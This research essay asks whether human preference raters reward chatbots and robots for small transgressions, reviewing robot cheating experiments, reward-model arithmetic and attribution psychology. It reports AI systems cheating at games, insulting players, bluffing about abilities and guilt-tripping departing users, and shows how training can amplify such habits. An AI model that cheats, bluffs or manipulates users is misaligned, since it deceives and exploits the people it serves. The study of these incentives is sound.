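# Do human raters reward small transgressions as signs of personality and agency?

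## What counts as a small transgression, and how could raters reward one?

Companies train chatbots partly on human choices. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and many thousands of these picks go into a scoring system that steers the chatbot's further training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is convenient because nobody has to write down what a good answer is, but that also means training can pass on whatever swayed the raters, including things no one meant to teach. For example, raters may favour a chatbot that teases them, swears, bluffs or cheats a little at a game, because such small misbehaviour makes it seem to have a personality and a will of its own.

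Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. One answer reads, "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight under the cold tap." The other gives the same instructions in the same words and adds, "Even you can't ruin this one." Both are right, but the rater (anyone who scores answers or chooses between them, whether a paid annotator, a volunteer or an ordinary user) picks the cheeky one. The rater may have laughed, felt that there was somebody at the other end, or simply liked the longer text, but the record contains only the question, the two answers and the winner. Training on that record will push the chatbot slightly towards answers like the cheeky one. Whether it learns to tease users, end with a remark to them, or just write an extra sentence depends on what the winning answers in the rest of the data have in common.

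### Whom the transgression wrongs

A small transgression is a minor breach of a rule or social expectation by an AI system or robot. The term covers very different kinds of behaviour, and the most useful way to sort them is by who is wronged.

Sometimes the transgression wrongs the rater. A robot that changes its hand from rock to paper after seeing its opponent's move cheats that opponent, and the remark about the egg mildly insults the person who asked. Other transgressions are against the operator, the company that runs the chatbot and sets its rules, as when a user asks for explicit roleplay and the chatbot supplies it although the rules forbid it. A bluff breaks the norm of truthfulness by claiming more confidence or ability than the system has grounds for, as when a text-only chatbot offers to draw a picture. A joke or a bit of slang in a formal setting wrongs nobody but still breaks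 an expectation.

Raters could reward each kind of transgression for a different reason. A user who asks for forbidden content and gets it can prefer that to a refusal without seeing any personality in the chatbot. A successful bluff goes unnoticed, so it can't make the chatbot look wilful, and raters who reward it are rewarding what looks like competence. A joke may win because it is funny. Cheating and insults are the best test of whether raters reward signs of agency, because they leave the rater worse off, and a preference for them would be hard to explain without something like that motive. They are also the transgressions one would least expect raters to reward.

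Raters who reward one kind of transgression may not reward another. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed several collections of human choices, including votes from LMArena, a public website where volunteers compare two anonymous chatbots. There, refusing to do what the user asked lowered an answer's win rate (the share of comparisons it wins) by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this pattern was strongest, one answer had correctly turned down a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. But on the same website, answers that claimed they could generate images did 3 points worse than answers that admitted they could not, so the refusal result doesn't show that these voters like rule-breaking in general. Two wrongs against the same person can also have different effects. In *Perceived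 Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), a robot cheated, cursed or insulted people at rock-paper-scissors, and only cheating made players significantly more likely than a control group to describe the robot as an agent.

### Four outcomes that can move apart

"People respond well to it" can mean at least four things. The first is attributed agency, the degree to which people see a system as having its own intentions, beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. Researchers measure this with rating scales or by reading how people describe the system afterwards. The second is engagement, which is how much people interact with the system, measured by words spoken, length of conversation or return visits. The third is liking and trust, which are judgments about whether the system is pleasant, fair, honest or safe to rely on. The fourth is which answer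 a rater picks in a comparison. RLHF usually uses these choices, while experiments with misbehaving robots have mostly measured the other three.

The four do not rise and fall together. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of a robot playing the game Battleship. When the robot cheated, its average rating for intentionality rose from 4.91 to 5.29 on a seven-point scale, while its rating for trustworthiness fell from 5.63 to 2.36.

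The clearest split in chatbot research is between engagement and trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of one chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the most humanlike version as more humanlike and sent it more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They then played a game with a real incentive, in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. The amounts they entrusted to the two versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out even a modest effect in the pooled sample. The humanlike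 design also did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest is a likely reason trust did not change. Apart from the informal tone, nothing in this design counts as a transgression, so the experiment provides evidence about how the outcomes relate to each other but hardly any about misbehaviour.

Annoyance can even increase engagement. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied companion chatbots that respond to a user's goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or by hinting that they have something left to tell. These replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, driven by anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. They also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, which a company that looked only at message counts would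 have missed.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and give five separate verdicts on each pair. Participants declared a tie on the overall winner only 10% of the time, but they declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time. So in more than half of the comparisons, the rater named a winner while seeing no difference in trustworthiness. Something other than trust decided those choices, possibly a bit of personality.

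### How a choice becomes a reward

Preference data record which of two or more responses a rater chose. *Preference Data*, a chapter by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert in a textbook on RLHF, describes the usual ways of gathering them. Paid annotators talk to a model and choose between two replies, following detailed instructions that the buyer and the data company have agreed on. Consumer products sometimes show a user two replies side by side and record the choice. Visitors to Arena (formerly LMArena) vote for one of two chatbots or declare a tie. Many applications collect only a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply.

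Anthropic's early interface offered annotators an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, but the company reduced each rating to a binary signal for training. A rater who loved the egg joke and one who found it slightly less dull than the alternative would therefore produce the same signal. Lambert points out that the preferred reply is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters actually show. If both replies always come from a model that never teases, raters can't reward teasing even if they like it.

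From these records developers fit a reward model, a model that scores responses and whose scores then serve to train the chatbot. It is usually a language model with an added output that produces a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a companion course, sets out the reasoning. Give each answer a positive strength, and let the chance that A beats B be A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Then write each strength as e raised to a score r, so that scores can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing through gives:

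P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each response a one-half chance of winning. Developers fit the reward model by showing it the winner and loser of each pair and adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the negative logarithm of the formula, with the winner in place of A.

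Suppose raters compare many minimal pairs, meaning two responses that differ in only one feature, here a cheeky closing remark. They choose the cheeky response 55% of the time. Widening the gap between the two scores would improve the fit on the 55 pairs in every hundred that the cheeky response won and worsen it on the 45 it lost. These effects balance when the predicted chance of the cheeky response winning is 0.55. Inverting the formula gives a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), so the cheeky remark adds about 0.20 units of reward.

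If raters picked a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, correctness would add about 2.20 units by the same arithmetic, and a cheeky wrong answer would still score far below a plain right one. But a chatbot that is already good gives mostly right answers, and between two right answers the 0.20 may be the only difference. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a reward model also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste and other qualities into one score. If the effects simply add up, a joke that adds 0.20 would more than offset slight dishonesty that lowers an answer's score by 0.15.

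The calculation also assumes minimal pairs, answers that differ only in the transgression, which ordinary preference data seldom contain. Cheeky answers may also be shorter or come from a better model, so a preference for those qualities can be mistaken for a preference for cheek. Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature that correlates with raters' choices even if it didn't cause any of them.

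### The hypothesis as a chain

Put together, the idea that raters reward small transgressions as signs of agency makes four claims:

1. A small transgression raises attributed agency.
2. Raters tend to choose the response that seems to come from more of an agent.
3. A reward model fitted to those choices gives transgressions a higher score.
4. Training on that score makes transgressions more common.

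Each claim could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. The step from reward to behaviour has a well-documented example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality favoured answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, and the harmless habit then grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers produced without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI traced the habit back to the reward but no further, so the case doesn't show whether any rater had wanted goblins.

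The claim that people choose whatever seems more like an agent looks the weakest. In an earlier experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76.2% of participants (the same figure, by coincidence) said they wanted a more humanlike AI than the one they had just talked to. But *HumT DumT* (2025), which measured human-like tone in more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets, found that users tended to mark such language down. In a smaller user study, people complained that pleasantries such as "happy to help" added words without information, and that phrases implying human experience could mislead. Cheek is very different from this kind of politeness, though, so users who dislike pleasantries might still like an insult.

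Even if every claim holds, the effect shrinks at each step. For example, if a cheeky remark raised attributed agency by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation added 0.20 units of reward, the remark would add 0.10 units through attributed agency, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.5%. An effect that small would be easy to miss in a few hundred comparisons.

Raters could also reward a transgression without seeing it as a sign of agency. They may prefer a joke because it is funny, or forbidden content because it is what the user asked for. Preference data might therefore favor transgressions even if the agency explanation is wrong. The cause matters a good deal to a developer who wants to fix the problem, though hardly to one who only wants to know whether a chatbot will become ruder. Telling raters to disregard personality would not change votes that never depended on it.

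## Do people see more agency in a robot that cheats, swears or insults?

The first claim in the chain is that a small transgression raises attributed agency. Researchers have tested it mainly on robots, usually with rock-paper-scissors, which is suitable because its rules are familiar, a round takes a few seconds, and a robot can cheat in plain view by changing its hand. People who meet a cheating robot describe it as an agent more often than people who meet a fair one. The evidence for swearing and insults is much thinner, and two experiments with other kinds of rule-breaking found the opposite effect.

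### The robot that changes its hand

The series began at Yale in 2010 with *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot*, by Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati. A member of the team remotely controlled Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant, as it played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with each participant. With one group, the robot played fairly throughout. With a second group, it falsely announced that it had won three rounds that it had lost or tied. With a third group, it made the same false announcement on three rounds and also changed its hand to the winning gesture.

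In both cheats, the robot claims a round it did not win, but players reacted to them differently. According to Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, the fair robot bored people, the false announcement seemed like a malfunction, and the changed hand seemed like cheating. People who saw the changed hand were also more engaged and attributed more agency to the robot. Looking back on the experiment ten years later, Yasuda and colleagues report that people attributed more agency to the robot when it cheated in either way than when it played fair, and the most when it changed its hand. They add that the measure was the number of words people spoke to the robot.

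So it mattered how the robot cheated. A false announcement could come from a faulty camera or a scoring bug, but a hand that changes from rock to paper at just the right moment is hard to explain as a fault. This makes the result harder to apply to chatbots, which can usually transgress only in words.

The changed hand was an unexpected movement and it altered the result of the round, and either of those might have impressed people even if nobody had thought of it as cheating. Litoiu and colleagues addressed this in 2015, in *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*. Their robot also changed its hand, but in four ways: to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie, or to turn a loss into a tie. All four break the rules and involve the same sort of movement. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, both during the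 game and afterwards. In its project report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced by the research grants database Grantome, the Yale team wrote that a robot that throws the match, by moving from a winning position to a losing one, triggers no attribution of agency.

When the robot cheats to turn a loss into a tie, it gains and the player loses a win, just as when it cheats to win, but the robot gains less. If any selfish cheat were enough to make people see agency, this version should have done about as well as the cheat to win, but it did worse. Perhaps a tie is too small a prize for people to think the robot wants it. The 2015 result is therefore much narrower than "people see a mind in a robot that breaks the rules".

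### Cheating, swearing and insults compared

Yasuda and colleagues asked whether other small transgressions make a robot seem to have as much agency as cheating does. They recruited 80 people from around Yale, with an average age of 23, and put 20 in each of four conditions. Everyone played 30 rounds against a NAO, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter controlled from outside the room. The robot played normally for the first ten rounds. In rounds 11 to 20, it did something special the first two times it lost, and it played normally again for the last ten rounds.

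The experimenters counted the words each player spoke, leaving out the chant of "rock, paper, scissors, shoot", and calculated what share of them came in the two special rounds.

| Condition | What the robot did after losing | Mean share of words in the two rounds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Changed its hand to the winning gesture and announced that it had won | 35.5% | 36.2 |
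| Insulting | Conceded, then told the player "you still suck at this game" | 15.1% | 28.2 |
| Cursing | Swore, then conceded | 10.1% | 18.7 |
| Control | Said it needed to stretch its hand, then opened and closed it | 6.5% | 10.7 |

A player who talked evenly throughout would speak 6.7% of their words in any two of the 30 rounds, so the stretching robot drew no extra talk. The cheating robot drew about five times that share. Cheating differed significantly from the control (p = 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a thousand such experiments) and from cursing (p = 0.011). The gap between cheating and insulting narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.061).

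In the cheating condition the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so some players must have devoted much of their talk to the cheat while others hardly commented on it. The measure is a share of what each player said, so it also doesn't show how much they said. Someone who said only "Hey, that's not fair" in the whole game would score 100%.

Players did react to the swearing and insults, though mostly not in words. Two coders watched the videos and classified the players' expressions as neutral, amused, angry, surprised or confused. On both occasions, all three transgressions produced far more emotion than the stretch did. The curse and the insult amused significantly more players than the cheat did, while the cheat produced more anger, confusion and surprise combined. A rater who rewards a robot for being funny would therefore have reason to favour the one that swears, regardless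 of how much agency they see in it.

The measure of attributed agency came from a questionnaire after the game. Players described the robot's behaviour in their own words, noted anything unusual, and said how well it had played and whether they would like to play again. Two coders, who did not know which condition each player had been in, then judged whether the answers described the robot as an agent ("The robot is cute and full of tricks"), mentioned beliefs, intentions or desires ("The robot rigged the game in his own favor"), or mentioned emotions. Players who faced the cheating robot were significantly more likely than the control group to describe it as an agent (p = 0.003) and to mention its beliefs, intentions or desires (p < 0.008). The conditions did not differ significantly in mentions of emotion, which is a little surprising because the robot swears when it loses.

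Players also rated the robot on seven-point scales. They judged the cheating robot less fair and less honest than the robot in each of the other three conditions. They judged the insulting robot more knowledgeable than the control robot, possibly because a robot that tells people they play badly seems to know the game. But that result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

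### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment supports the conclusion that cheating makes a robot seem to have a mind, but it does not show that swearing has no such effect. Yasuda and colleagues found more attributions of agency and intention for all three transgressions than for the stretch, though for cursing and insults the difference was too small to be sure of. Cheating also did not differ significantly from cursing or insulting in attributed agency.

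With 20 people in each group, even a large difference can be "too small to be sure of". Suppose the coders had found an agent in 14 of 20 answers about a cheating robot and in 8 of 20 about a cursing one. That is 70% against 40%, but a standard chi-squared test would give a value of 3.64, below the 3.84 needed for significance. Correcting for testing several pairs at once would raise that threshold. So cursing could raise attributed agency by a fair amount, and an experiment of this size would probably miss it.

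Unlike the curse and the insult, the cheat also changed the outcome of the round, turning the player's win into a loss. Someone who has just lost a point unfairly has a reason to argue, and arguing adds to the word count whether or not the player sees a mind in the machine. But losing does not necessarily change how people judge a machine. In *Robots Playing Fair?* (Biswas and Murray, 2025), 71 people played rock-paper-scissors against either the humanoid robot Pepper or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and winning or losing had no significant effect on how much they trusted their opponent.

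The robot used exactly the same curse or insult both times, while its cheating depended on what the player's hand showed. Yasuda and colleagues concede that the second curse may no longer have surprised anyone and may even have made the robot seem more robotic. They suggest varying the lines in future.

*The effects of an impolite vs. a polite robot playing rock-paper-scissors*, a small Spanish experiment by Castro-González, Castillo and colleagues, compared rude and polite versions of a plush robot called Mini. The robot played without a hidden operator and picked its remarks at random from a stock of phrases. The rude version called people lousy players, accused them of cheating when they won, and told them off when its sensor failed to see their hand. Players then filled in a standard questionnaire about robots. The two versions did not differ significantly in how humanlike, alive or intelligent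 they seemed, but players liked the polite one more and found it more engaging.

This null result is weak evidence because it rests on only 12 people, five with the polite robot and seven with the rude one. With so few, only a very large difference could have shown up. The polite robot was also not a neutral comparison. It congratulated people on their play and put its own wins down to luck, and a player might see as much personality in that as in an insult.

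The written answers in the Yale experiment also have a weakness. The natural way to report the changed hand is "it cheated", which implies that the robot acted on purpose, whereas a player can report the curse as "it swore" without implying anything about what the robot wanted. Many players no doubt did mean that the robot cheated on purpose, but part of the gap between the cheating robot and the control may come from the word itself. Blinding the coders to the condition could not solve this, because an answer that mentions cheating reveals the condition.

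### Watching a robot cheat somebody else

People who lose a round to a cheating robot may talk about its intentions just because they are annoyed. Ullman and colleagues avoided this problem in 2014 by showing videos of a Battleship game to viewers who had no stake in it. They recruited 200 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 179 after checks on attention and understanding. The viewers watched a player called Kevin play a simplified version of the game against a man called David. Kevin was a NAO robot for 92 viewers and a human for the other 87. Each viewer saw Kevin play one game honestly and cheat in another, and half saw the honest game first. To cheat, Kevin moved a ship out of the line of fire and called David's hit a miss. The instructions had told viewers that players may not move ships once the game has begun.

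Kevin won in both videos, so viewers saw the same result whether he cheated or played honestly. This removes one of the difficulties with rock-paper-scissors. Viewers rated him from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Honest robot | Cheating robot | Honest human | Cheating human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 4.91 | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.81 |
| Intelligence | 4.95 | 5.22 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.63 | 2.36 | 5.38 | 1.88 |

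Cheating significantly raised intentionality ratings overall (p < 0.001), by 0.79 points for the human and 0.38 for the robot. The difference between those gains was not quite significant (p = 0.09), so it may be due to chance. Still, if transgressions were a particularly good way for a machine to seem like somebody, we would expect the robot to gain more than the human, but it gained about half as much.

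The robot's gain is also small in absolute terms. Judging by the published standard errors, it was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. In the earlier worked example, a gain of that size would give the cheating robot a win rate of about 51%, not counting the drop in trust, which was more than eight times as large as the gain.

Even this modest effect depends on a single question. Viewers rated Kevin's "intentionality" just after watching him move a ship or leave it in place, so some may have rated whether the move was deliberate rather than what sort of being Kevin was. Ullman and colleagues suspect that the question confused people.

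Cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less intelligent, and this contrast was significant (p = 0.01). Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers compared each player with a typical member of its kind, so cheating looked like an advanced trick for a robot and a stupid one for a person. They also think novelty may have helped, in which case the effect would fade as people got used to cheating robots. The Yale team's project report lists this result among its three main findings, as evidence that cheating enhances people's view of a robot's intelligence and capability, which is a strong claim to base on a difference of about a quarter of a point.

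### Other broken rules, and the opposite result

Cheating at a game is an unusual kind of transgression, with a clear rule, victim and prize. The effect reversed when researchers tested everyday manners. In *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, Frazier, McCurry and colleagues (2022) showed each participant one 30-second video of a large wheeled humanoid called DRC-HUBO. In the queue videos, the robot either joined the end of the queue or cut in. In the lift videos, it either kept an arm's length from the other person or crowded them.

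After exclusions, the experiment had 122 participants. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the well-behaved robot rated its behaviour as more intentional (6.14 against 5.41) and the robot as more aware of what it was doing (5.83 against 4.88). Both differences were about half a standard deviation, roughly twice the effect of cheating in the Battleship videos and in the opposite direction. Ratings of whether the robot had wanted to do what it did were not significantly different between the two versions (5.41 and 5.03).

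This also replicated a 2019 study by Korman and colleagues, which found the same pattern with the same set of videos. Frazier and colleagues cite Yasuda's experiment as further support, saying that it found no increase in attributed agency from breaking norms. That fairly describes the results for cursing and insults, but it leaves out the cheating condition, where attributed agency clearly increased.

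The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile than they look, because rudeness is a poor sign of agency when people can't tell it from clumsiness. A viewer who suspects that a robot cut into a queue because it hadn't noticed the queue will give it a low score for awareness. In the 2010 experiment, players thought the rule-breaking robot was malfunctioning when all it did was announce the wrong winner. When Frazier and colleagues tested their videos beforehand, viewers did not clearly recognise littering as a breach, and they could not tell when the robot was supposed to have made an honest mistake.

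A robot's words alone can sometimes lead people to see agency in it, at least when money is at stake. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* describes an experiment in which people could win $20 by finding seven items in two minutes, with a robot called Robovie as the judge. The task was easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie insisted each time that the person had found only five and had lost. Robovie only made a false claim, much as Nico had in 2010, but people held it morally accountable instead of dismissing the claim as a malfunction. Robovie miscounted for everyone, though, so there was no honest version to compare it with. People might have held it responsible for its decisions anyway, especially as it had spent time getting acquainted with them before the game.

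More recent work has focused on the negative effects of transgressions. *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) found that a robot's cheating and loud noises during a competitive scavenger hunt harmed trust and enjoyment and made people more uncomfortable.

### How far the measures can be trusted

These experiments are not fully independent of one another. Scassellati is an author of all four Yale papers, and the 2020 team reused the 2010 questionnaire and the 2015 protocol. If that questionnaire prompts people to talk about cheating and tricks, it will do so in every experiment that uses it. The two experiments with the opposite result also share authors, videos and rating questions. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how the two groups measured agency. The Yale rock-paper-scissors experiments relied on what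 people said to the robot and wrote about it, whereas the other group asked people directly whether the robot acted intentionally and knew what it was doing.

Counting the words people say to a robot is the weakest of these methods for finding out whether they see agency in it, because word counts measure engagement. People also talk to machines such as jammed printers, and a player who tells a robot that it miscounted may believe only that it miscounted. Free descriptions come closer to measuring attributed agency, but they have the vocabulary problem already mentioned. Direct questions avoid that problem, but a person who agrees that a robot acted "intentionally" may mean only that it carried out its program.

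The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) is a better instrument, but it came too late to be used in the cheating experiments. Its developers, Trafton, McCurry and colleagues, say that people perceive agency when they think an entity's actions come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings and less from its surroundings. The scale has an attention check and 13 statements for respondents to judge, including whether the entity acts with purpose, has goals and can create new ones, wanted to perform its actions, can show emotions, and treats others as if they had a mind.

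Using several statements makes one confusing word matter less and lets a researcher see which part of the impression has changed. Cheating might raise the scores for goals, and swearing the score for emotions. An insult might raise the score for treating others as if they had a mind, since there is little point in insulting something without one. Researchers would need to use the scale carefully with chatbots, because one statement is that the entity can communicate with people, and any chatbot would score highly on that before it misbehaved.

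## Why would breaking a rule suggest a mind?

A robot seems more like an agent when it cheats to win, but less like one when it jumps a queue. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why breaking a rule might suggest a mind, nearly all of them about people rather than machines. These explanations differ on which transgressions should have this effect, and so on what a chatbot would have to do to seem wilful.

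### Behaviour that the situation does not explain

People learn little about someone from behaviour that the situation already explains. A shop assistant who smiles at customers may be friendly or may just be doing the job, but one who scowls at them is probably in a bad mood. In 1965 the psychologists Jones and Davis developed this idea into a theory of "correspondent inference", which means inferring from an act that the person has a matching trait. According to the restatement in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), observers learn most from an act that seems freely chosen and was improbable beforehand.

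Jones and Davis had already tested this with Gergen in 1961, in an experiment described in Open Textbooks' *Making Inferences about Personality* (2016). Participants saw a recorded interview with a man who wanted to be either an astronaut, which meant days alone in a capsule, or a submariner, which meant living at close quarters with a crew. He described himself as either an introvert or an extravert. Participants then estimated what percentage of extraverted answers he would give if he were completely honest. When he claimed the personality that suited the job, they estimated 71% for both jobs, so their estimate did not depend on which type he claimed to be. When he claimed the wrong personality for the job, they estimated 91% if he had called himself an extravert and 45% if he had called himself an introvert.

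To study the role of choice, Jones and Harris had 51 students read an essay about Castro's Cuba and judge the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). When the writer had chosen the side, the average judgment was 59.6 for a pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for an anti-Castro one. When an instructor had assigned it, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Choice made more difference for the pro-Castro essay, which expressed the unexpected opinion, but this contrast was not statistically significant in this first experiment.

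The 21-point gap between the two assigned essays is the more relevant result for robots. The assignment fully explained what each writer had said, yet students still took the essays as evidence of what the writers believed. A robot following a script has even less choice than a student following an instructor. If people make the same mistake with machines, they may see an intention behind a robot's cheating even when they know somebody programmed it.

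Later research gave less support to the idea that departing from a role is especially revealing. Calder (1974), in *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior*, showed that one attempt to extend the astronaut result had failed to separate people's role performance from their occupation, and that occupation alone could have produced the finding. Colomy and Rhoades, in *Role Performance and Person Perception*, found in an experiment that neither keeping to a role nor departing from it was consistently more informative.

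### One cheat against one fair game

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system with its own goals cheats in 10% of games and a scripted one in 1%. By Bayes' rule, seeing a system cheat in one game multiplies the odds that it has its own goals by ten. Seeing it play a fair game multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.

An observer who starts by giving "own goals" a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) will raise it to about 53% (odds of 10 to 9) after one cheat. One fair game would lower it only from 10% to 9.2%. Because both kinds of system almost always play fair, it would take about 24 fair games to offset a single cheat.

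The result depends on the ratio between the two percentages, not on how rare the act is. If both kinds of system stop to stretch a hand in 1% of games, a stretch is as rare as a scripted cheat but does not change the odds. A faulty robot might also announce a win falsely, so a false announcement is weaker evidence of a mind than a changed hand.

### When good manners suggest more of a mind

*Beyond Programming* (Korman, McCurry and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people infer mental states from a robot's norm violations as they do from a person's. As Yasuda and colleagues summarise the reasoning, the norm itself explains why someone puts rubbish in a bin, whereas littering has to be explained by something about the person, such as laziness or indifference to the environment. Korman and colleagues were surprised to find that participants attributed mental states to the robot that kept the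 norms at least as much as to the one that broke them, and perhaps more.

The calculation can account for this if people attribute a robot's rudeness to clumsiness. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a scripted robot accidentally cuts into a queue 30% of the time, while a robot with goals and good perception cuts in 10% of the time. Cutting in now divides the odds that the robot has its own goals by three, and joining the end of the queue raises them by about 29%, so the same reasoning leads the observer to the opposite conclusion.

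That flexibility is also a weakness, because anyone who picks the percentages after seeing the results can explain any result. A fair test would ask people how often they think each kind of machine would cheat, swear or jump a queue before showing them the behaviour.

People readily apply words like "lie" to machines. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, told 333 Americans about a hotel receptionist called Ken, either a human or a robot, who thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is out. In both versions, 92% said that Ken had lied. When the manager had just left, so that Ken's statement was true by accident, 64% still said the robot had lied, judging it by what it believed. However, the experiment can't show that a lie makes people see a mind, because Kneer had told participants what the robot "knows" and "thinks". People get no such description when a chatbot bluffs.

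### Cheats, losses and harmful side effects

Other explanations give a special role to harm or exploitation. Litoiu's team at Yale attributed its rock-paper-scissors results to a "cheating detector", a mental capacity that they said evolved to protect people from exploitation. The idea goes back to the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who reported in 1989 that people do much better at one kind of logic puzzle when solving it means catching someone who takes a benefit without meeting the condition for it. Her puzzles were about people, who are already assumed to have minds, so her results don't by themselves show that cheating makes a machine seem to have one.

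The player may instead see an agent because something bad has happened, whether or not anyone cheated. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), Carey Morewedge had people play a game in which a partner proposes how to divide some money. They more often thought the partner was a human rather than a computer when the offer was unusually bad than when it was unusually good. This held even when the human partner had no money at stake, so greed can't be the whole explanation. In other experiments, people were more likely to suspect that another participant had influenced a gamble when they lost than when they won, although they knew the two outcomes were equally probable.

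Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, found something similar in six-month-olds. The infants watched a toy horse struggle to open a box until a mechanical claw either helped it or slammed the lid. They then saw the claw repeatedly grasp one of two toys. After the toys changed places, infants who expected the claw to keep the same goal would look longer if it reached for the other toy. Infants showed this expectation only for the claw that had slammed the lid. The claw had harmed the horse, not the infants, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on resentment at one's own loss. However, the groups were small, and Hamlin and Baron enlarged them from 16 to 20 after looking at preliminary results, a practice that makes chance findings more likely.

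Harm also affects whether people call an act intentional. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme while saying that he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. Knobe suggested that this might be because people are readier to blame than to praise.

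Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, argue instead that this "side-effect effect" is a sensible inference from broken norms. Everyone has a reason to follow a norm, so someone who breaks it must have had a stronger reason not to. To separate norms from harm, they described a plan with a 25% risk of environmental damage and varied only the industry's limit for such risk. In one version, 431 participants rated the harm as more intentional when the limit was 5% (an average of 4.96 out of 7) than when it was 45% (4.42). The pattern also appeared with mere conventions, such as what colour a product should be.

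They also moved the story into a world of supervillains, where doing good breaks the rules. There the usual gap disappeared, and people rated helpful side effects as slightly more intentional than harmful ones, which is hard to explain by blame alone. But the chairman and the villains have minds in every version, so these experiments measure which acts people call deliberate. People could rate a robot's acts as more deliberate without seeing the robot as any more like a person.

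### Freedom and plain surprise

The psychologist Gerben van Kleef and colleagues proposed in 2011, in *Breaking the Rules to Rise to Power*, that people who break norms seem powerful because they seem free to do as they please. In one experiment, participants watched a man in a café put his feet on a chair and flick ash on the floor. They judged him more powerful than a man who behaved politely. This explanation could apply well to a chatbot, because users know that a company has given it rules, and breaking them may look like independence. But the research was about people, who are agents whether or not they are powerful.

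Behaviour can be surprising without breaking a norm. Hamlin and Baron cite research in which people attributed more agency to computers that malfunctioned more often, although a malfunction breaks no promise and serves no goal. Uttich and Lombrozo suspect that merely unusual behaviour is informative too. If most people drink their coffee black, we learn about someone's taste when they add cream and sugar, but almost nothing when they drink it black. A theory based on surprise alone would go further and predict that any odd behaviour makes a robot seem more like an agent.

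### Four cases that separate the explanations

The table shows the change in attributed agency we would expect from each explanation. The entries are inferences from the theories, because no one who proposed them made predictions for these exact cases.

| Explanation | Cheat that helps the player | Harmless oddity | Swear word after losing | Repeated offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondent inference | Rise | Slight rise | Rise | Smaller rise, now that people expect it |
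| Cheating detector | None | None | None | Rise with each cheat |
| Negativity bias | None | None | Little, as the player has won | Rise with each loss |
| Side-effect effect, as blame | Less than for a harmful cheat | None | Rise if people blame the robot | Unclear |
| Freedom and power | Rise | None | Rise | Rise while it goes unpunished |
| Surprise | Rise | Rise | Rise | Fades |

Cheating that helps the player is the strongest evidence against several of these explanations. A robot that changes its hand in order to lose is surprising, breaks the rules and departs from the role of an opponent, but the Yale team found that this doesn't lead people to attribute agency to it. Surprise and freedom therefore can't be enough. Correspondent inference can explain the result only if observers also consider what the robot could have wanted, since a robot that wanted to win would be unlikely to lose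 a round on purpose.

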